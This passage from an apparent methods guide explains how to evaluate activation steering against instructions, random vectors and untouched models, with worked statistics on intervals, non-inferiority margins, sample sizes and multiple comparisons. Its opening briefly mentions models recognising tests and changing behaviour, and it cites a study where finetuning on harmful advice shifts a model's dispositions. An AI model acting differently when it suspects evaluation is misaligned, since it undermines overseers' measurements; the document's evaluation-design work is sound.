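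*The instruction would change what the researchers are measuring.* If they want to know how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test, telling it "This is not a test" brings up the idea they want to remove, and might make the model more suspicious. They should instead compare steering with a more realistic scenario. They can remove clues such as invented company names and implausibly convenient evidence, or start from records of real use. They can then measure how often the model mentions a test and how often it misbehaves under each method. If rewriting the scenario works as well as steering, they can avoid the side effects of editing activations.

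*When the aim is to understand a mechanism*, an SAE feature offered as an explanation should be compared with simpler directions in the same activations, because an instruction explains nothing about the activations. *Steering Without Breaking* included three such directions: the average difference between two sets of examples, the direction of a linear probe, and the main direction of variation. To test how well each direction explains the mechanism, researchers should use it to predict what will happen when they edit the activations in a new situation. If the average difference predicts the results as well as the SAE feature does, the SAE has added nothing to the explanation, however sensible the feature's description sounds.

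## What each pattern of results lets you claim

In an experiment with both an inert control and a strong simple baseline, the technique may beat both arms, only the control, only the baseline, or neither. Here, the technique beats an arm if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them excludes zero and favors the technique. If it doesn't beat an arm, it may have done worse, or the experiment may have been too small to show which did better.

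| Steering beats | Claim this supports | Likeliest mistake | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the random vector and the instruction | The vector's direction matters, and steering did better than this instruction on this test | Claiming that steering beats prompting in general, when the instruction was weak or steering damaged other abilities | Tune the instruction as hard as the vector, test other abilities, and repeat on another model |
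| Only the random vector | The direction matters, but there is no evidence that steering is the better choice | Treating a real effect as a useful one | Add steering to the instruction, and compare with the instruction plus a random vector |
| Only the instruction | Steering did better than this instruction, but there is no evidence that its direction is the reason | Crediting the direction | Compare every arm with the untouched model, and try more random vectors |
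| Neither, although the instruction beats the untouched model | This test found no benefit from the vector's direction | Concluding that steering does nothing, when the interval still allows a useful effect | Use more prompts, or stop if the interval already rules out a useful effect |
| Neither, and the instruction doesn't beat the untouched model | Nothing about steering, because the test may be unable to detect any improvement | Calling the result a tie | Find prompts that elicit the behaviour, check the judge, and start again |

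The last row applies only when no two arms clearly differ. If steering beats the random vector but the instruction has no effect, the test can evidently detect an improvement, and the instruction was a weak baseline.

If steering beats only the instruction, the instruction may have made things worse. Suppose the untouched model flatters on 40% of prompts, the model with a random vector on 41%, the steered model on 39% and the instructed model on 52%. Steering beats the instruction by 13 points but barely improves on the untouched model. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the ICH guideline, similarly treats beating an existing drug as good evidence that a new one works, unless the existing drug is harmful.

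A well-run experiment can also find no effect in one setting when there is a large effect in another. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how finetuning on subtly harmful medical advice changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. The inert control was the same model finetuned on correct advice. When 75% of the advice was harmful and the model reasoned before answering, Qwen3.5-9B gave acceptable answers to questions about its own interests 1.2 points less often than the control, with an interval from 3.2 points less often to 1.4 points more often. The test was sensitive enough to detect a 12-point drop when all the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model finetuned on 75% harmful advice did 30 points worse than the control.

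### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has built a steering vector to reduce an unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, and tests it in a six-arm experiment on one model. Each arm gets its own 400 independent prompts.

| Arm | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Untouched model | 40% |
| Matched random vector | 36% |
| Steering | 18% |
| Instruction | 15% |
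| Instruction plus random vector | 15% |
| Instruction plus steering | 9% |

For two arms with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ prompts each, the 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment with new prompts. For the random vector and steering, it is $\sqrt{0.000576 + 0.000369}$, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points on either side, so the interval runs from 12 to 24 points.

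| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched minus random vector | 4 | −2.7 to 10.7 |
| Untouched minus instruction | 25 | 19.1 to 30.9 |
| Random vector minus steering | 18 | 12.0 to 24.0 |
| Steering minus instruction | 3 | −2.1 to 8.1 |
| Instruction plus random vector, minus instruction plus steering | 6 | 1.5 to 10.5 |

The instruction clearly beats the untouched model, so the test can detect a method that works. Steering clearly beats the random vector, so its direction probably matters. The interval doesn't account for variation between random vectors, so the researcher would still need to test more of them.

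Steering did 3 points worse than the instruction, but the interval includes zero, so this experiment can't show which is better. It also can't show that steering "matches" the instruction, because steering could be 8 points worse.

The add-on comparison is the best practical argument for using the vector. Someone who already uses the instruction can expect adding steering to reduce unwanted behaviour by about 6 points, though the reduction could be as small as 1.5. If a paper reported only the fall from 40% to 9%, steering would seem to account for all 31 points, although the instruction alone accounts for 25.

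Steering lowers the rate of unwanted behaviour by 18 points when used alone (from 36% to 18%) but by only 6 on top of the instruction (from 15% to 9%). The gain shrank largely because the instruction had left less unwanted behaviour to remove. In proportion, steering cuts the behaviour by half on its own and by two fifths on top of the instruction, so the smaller gain in points doesn't show that the two methods mostly fix the same failures.

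The random vector in this example lowered the unwanted behaviour slightly, so steering looks better against the untouched model (22 points) than against the random vector (18 points). In the story experiment by Jung and colleagues, the random direction had the opposite effect to steering. At the second-highest strength, adding the probe's direction raised the share of social events by 17.1 points compared with no steering, while the random direction lowered it by 6.6, leaving a gap of 23.7 points between the two. The comparison with no steering is the one that matters to a user, because no one would use a random vector instead. The experiment did not test simply asking the model for more social events, so it provides no evidence that steering is a better way to get them.

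### Choosing a margin before the run

The researcher might only need to show that steering is nearly as good as the instruction. This is a claim of non-inferiority, and it requires a margin, set before the experiment, for how much worse steering can acceptably be. If that margin was 5 extra points of unwanted behaviour, the upper end of the interval for steering minus the instruction has to be below 5. It is 8.1, so the researcher has not shown non-inferiority.

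The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the ways such an interval can fall. Here are five possibilities for steering, again with invented numbers and a 5-point margin:

| Interval for steering minus instruction | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −9 to −2 | Steering is better |
| −4 to 3 | Steering is non-inferior, and may be better or worse |
| 2 to 4 | Steering is worse, but still non-inferior |
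| −2 to 8 | The experiment can't settle the matter |
| 6 to 14 | Steering is worse by more than the margin |

A technique can be both non-inferior and reliably worse, as in the third row. With 10,000 prompts per arm and the same rates of 18% and 15%, the interval for the difference would run from 2.0 to 4.0 percentage points. Steering would then be reliably worse than the instruction, but by an amount the researcher had agreed to tolerate. A paper that uses the word "non-inferior" should therefore give the margin beside it.

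How many prompts would the claim need? For an 80% chance of success, the number per arm is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_s(1-p_s) + p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{\big(M - (p_s - p_i)\big)^2}$$

where $p_s$ and $p_i$ are the true rates with steering and with the instruction, and $M$ is the margin. If both true rates are 15%, a margin of 5 points takes about 800 prompts per arm. If steering is really 3 points worse, only 2 points separate the truth from the margin, and the number rises to about 5,400.

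Passing with a margin as large as the instruction's whole effect would show only that steering does something. In the example, the instruction removes at least 19 points, going by the low end of its interval. Steering would easily pass with a 19-point margin, but that would add nothing to the direct comparison with the untouched model. With a 5-point margin, steering can fall short of the instruction by only about a quarter of those 19 points.

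The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said in its 2005 guideline that the margin, the largest loss to accept, needs both a clinical and a statistical justification, and that no rule covers every case. For an alignment technique, the natural way to set the margin is to ask what the technique offers in exchange for the loss. If steering kept working after users told the model to ignore its instructions, a developer might reasonably accept a flattery score a few points higher. If steering offers nothing that the instruction lacks, the developer has no reason to accept any loss, and steering has to do better than the instruction.

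When a researcher sets the margin for "no effect" matters as much as how wide it is. A researcher who has already seen an interval from −2.1 to 8.1 can pick a margin of 10 and claim to have shown no effect. Kaplan used a margin of 5 points and states that it was not fixed before the measurements. Because Kaplan discloses this, readers know to consider applying their own margin, which they can do with any paper that reports the whole interval.

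### Why a rival takes more prompts

As in drug trials, a comparison with a working rival usually has to detect a smaller difference, so it needs more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided 5% test, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. For two equal arms, this gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

prompts per arm, where $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 63 prompts per arm, and an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570.

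In the invented example, a researcher would need about 92 prompts per arm to detect the gap between 36% with the random vector and 18% with steering. The add-on comparison would take about 460 per arm, and detecting the gap between 18% with steering and 15% with the instruction would take about 2,400. The 400 prompts per arm were therefore far more than enough for the random-vector comparison, slightly too few for the add-on comparison, and a sixth of the number needed for the instruction comparison.

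This suggests giving some arms more prompts than others. The FDA's version of E10 mentions making the active groups in a three-arm trial larger than the placebo group, to compare the two drugs more precisely. An AI researcher with a limited budget could likewise spend most of it on the steering and instruction arms.

Running the same prompts through every arm saves much more, because differences between prompts cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired difference as

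$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two arms' scores on the same prompts. If $\rho$ is zero, pairing gains nothing.

Suppose the researcher had run the same 400 prompts through both arms. The steered model misbehaves on 72 of them and the instructed model on 60, as before, and 40 prompts are on both lists. The correlation between the two arms' results is then about 0.53. The standard error of the difference falls from 2.6 points to 1.8, and the interval narrows from (−2.1, 8.1) to (−0.5, 6.5). That still doesn't show non-inferiority, but detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,130 prompts shared by both arms, instead of 2,400 separate prompts for each arm.

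In an example, Miller says a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but the formula gives a reduction of half when both arms vary equally. The same error affects Miller's advice that a new test should contain at least 1,000 questions, which comes from a calculation for detecting a 3-point gap. The corrected figure is about 730 questions.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, since many models answer partly at random. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one nearly halves the smallest detectable difference. Extra answers can't remove the luck in choosing the questions, so the gains eventually level off.

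These formulas assume that the prompts are independent, and often they aren't. If the 400 prompts were really 100 situations with four wordings each, and the model always behaved the same way across the four, the experiment would have only 100 independent observations and the intervals should be twice as wide. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The remedy is to treat each situation as one unit, as Kaplan did with questions that came in six wordings. None of this takes new mathematics, and the statistical routines in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, are all decades old.

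### Correcting for several comparisons

Six arms can form 15 pairs, and every extra comparison is another chance to mistake a random difference for an effect. In Kaplan's experiment, each of 40 versions of the models answered the questions about self-interest twice, and Kaplan compared each version's two sets of answers. The true difference was zero every time, but 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero, as expected at the 5% level.

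Holm's method is a common correction for multiple comparisons. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. Going in that order, results count as significant until the first adjusted p-value that isn't below 0.05. That result and all later ones don't count.

In the invented example, the add-on comparison has a p-value of about 0.009. If the researcher planned only three comparisons (steering against the random vector, steering against the instruction, and the add-on), Holm's method multiplies this p-value by 2, which leaves it well below 0.05. If the researcher tested all 15 pairs, nine of the others have smaller p-values, so the method multiplies this one by 6, which puts it just above 0.05. A short list of comparisons fixed in advance therefore makes the claim easier to support from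 the same data.

Correcting for multiple comparisons changed one of Jung and colleagues' conclusions. At the third-lowest of their six strengths, adding the probe's direction raised the share of social events by 5.9 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 5.6. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. After Holm's correction for the two comparisons, both p-values were 0.055, and the researchers did not count the result as significant. They corrected within each strength but not across all six, so a significant result at only one strength would still have been weak evidence.

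Another approach is to fix the order of the tests and stop at the first failure, which lets each test use the full 5% level. The EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a natural order for three-arm trials, with the comparison against placebo before the one against the working drug. For the steering example, a sensible order would be the instruction against the untouched model, steering against the random vector, the add-on comparison, and finally non-inferiority. The first three tests succeed and the last fails. If the researcher had put non-inferiority before the add-on comparison, testing would have stopped there, and the 6-point gain could not have counted as confirmed.

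### Reporting the cost beside the effect

A statistically significant gain may still not justify a technique's side effects. In a million conversations like the test prompts, adding steering to the instruction would prevent about 60,000 flattering replies, with an interval from about 15,000 to 105,000. If steering also made the model wrong on 1% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, and every conversation contained one such question, it would add 10,000 errors. Whether the gain outweighs those errors depends on how much harm a flattering reply does compared with a wrong one, which a significance test doesn't measure.

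Readers can only make this judgement if the results table shows every arm's side effects and requirements next to its effect. Useful columns are accuracy on unrelated tasks, refusals of harmless requests, the computing needed to set up and run the method, and whether it needs access to the model's activations. The measured side effects need intervals too, because "no significant loss of accuracy" on 100 questions could still mean a loss of several points.

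In Jung and colleagues' experiment, doubling the strength from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the gain in social events from 17 points to 26. None of the 100 stories fell apart or lacked events at the lower setting, but at the highest the annotating model marked 5 as degenerate and found no events in 7. The researchers kept the failed stories in the average and scored the ones without events as zero. Dropping the failed stories would have made the highest setting look better than it was.

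### A checklist for reading a paper

1. Find the untouched model's score. Without it, nobody can tell how much any method changed.
2. Find the inert control and work out exactly what it leaves out. Check how many random vectors or shuffles the researchers tried.
3. Find the strong simple baseline and read its actual wording or settings. Check that it received as much tuning as the new method.
4. Check that the baseline beats the untouched model. If it doesn't, and no other arms differ, ignore any claim of a tie.
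5. Look for an interval on each difference, not just on each score. Check that it compares the arms prompt by prompt where they share prompts, and treats reworded prompts as a group.
6. Where the paper calls two methods "comparable", look for a margin and for when the researchers chose it. If there is none, compare the worst end of the interval with the loss you would accept.
7. Count the comparisons, strengths and layers the researchers tried, including any that appear only in an appendix.
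8. Look for an arm that adds the new method to the baseline, and for the costs of every arm.
9. Count the models as well as the prompts.
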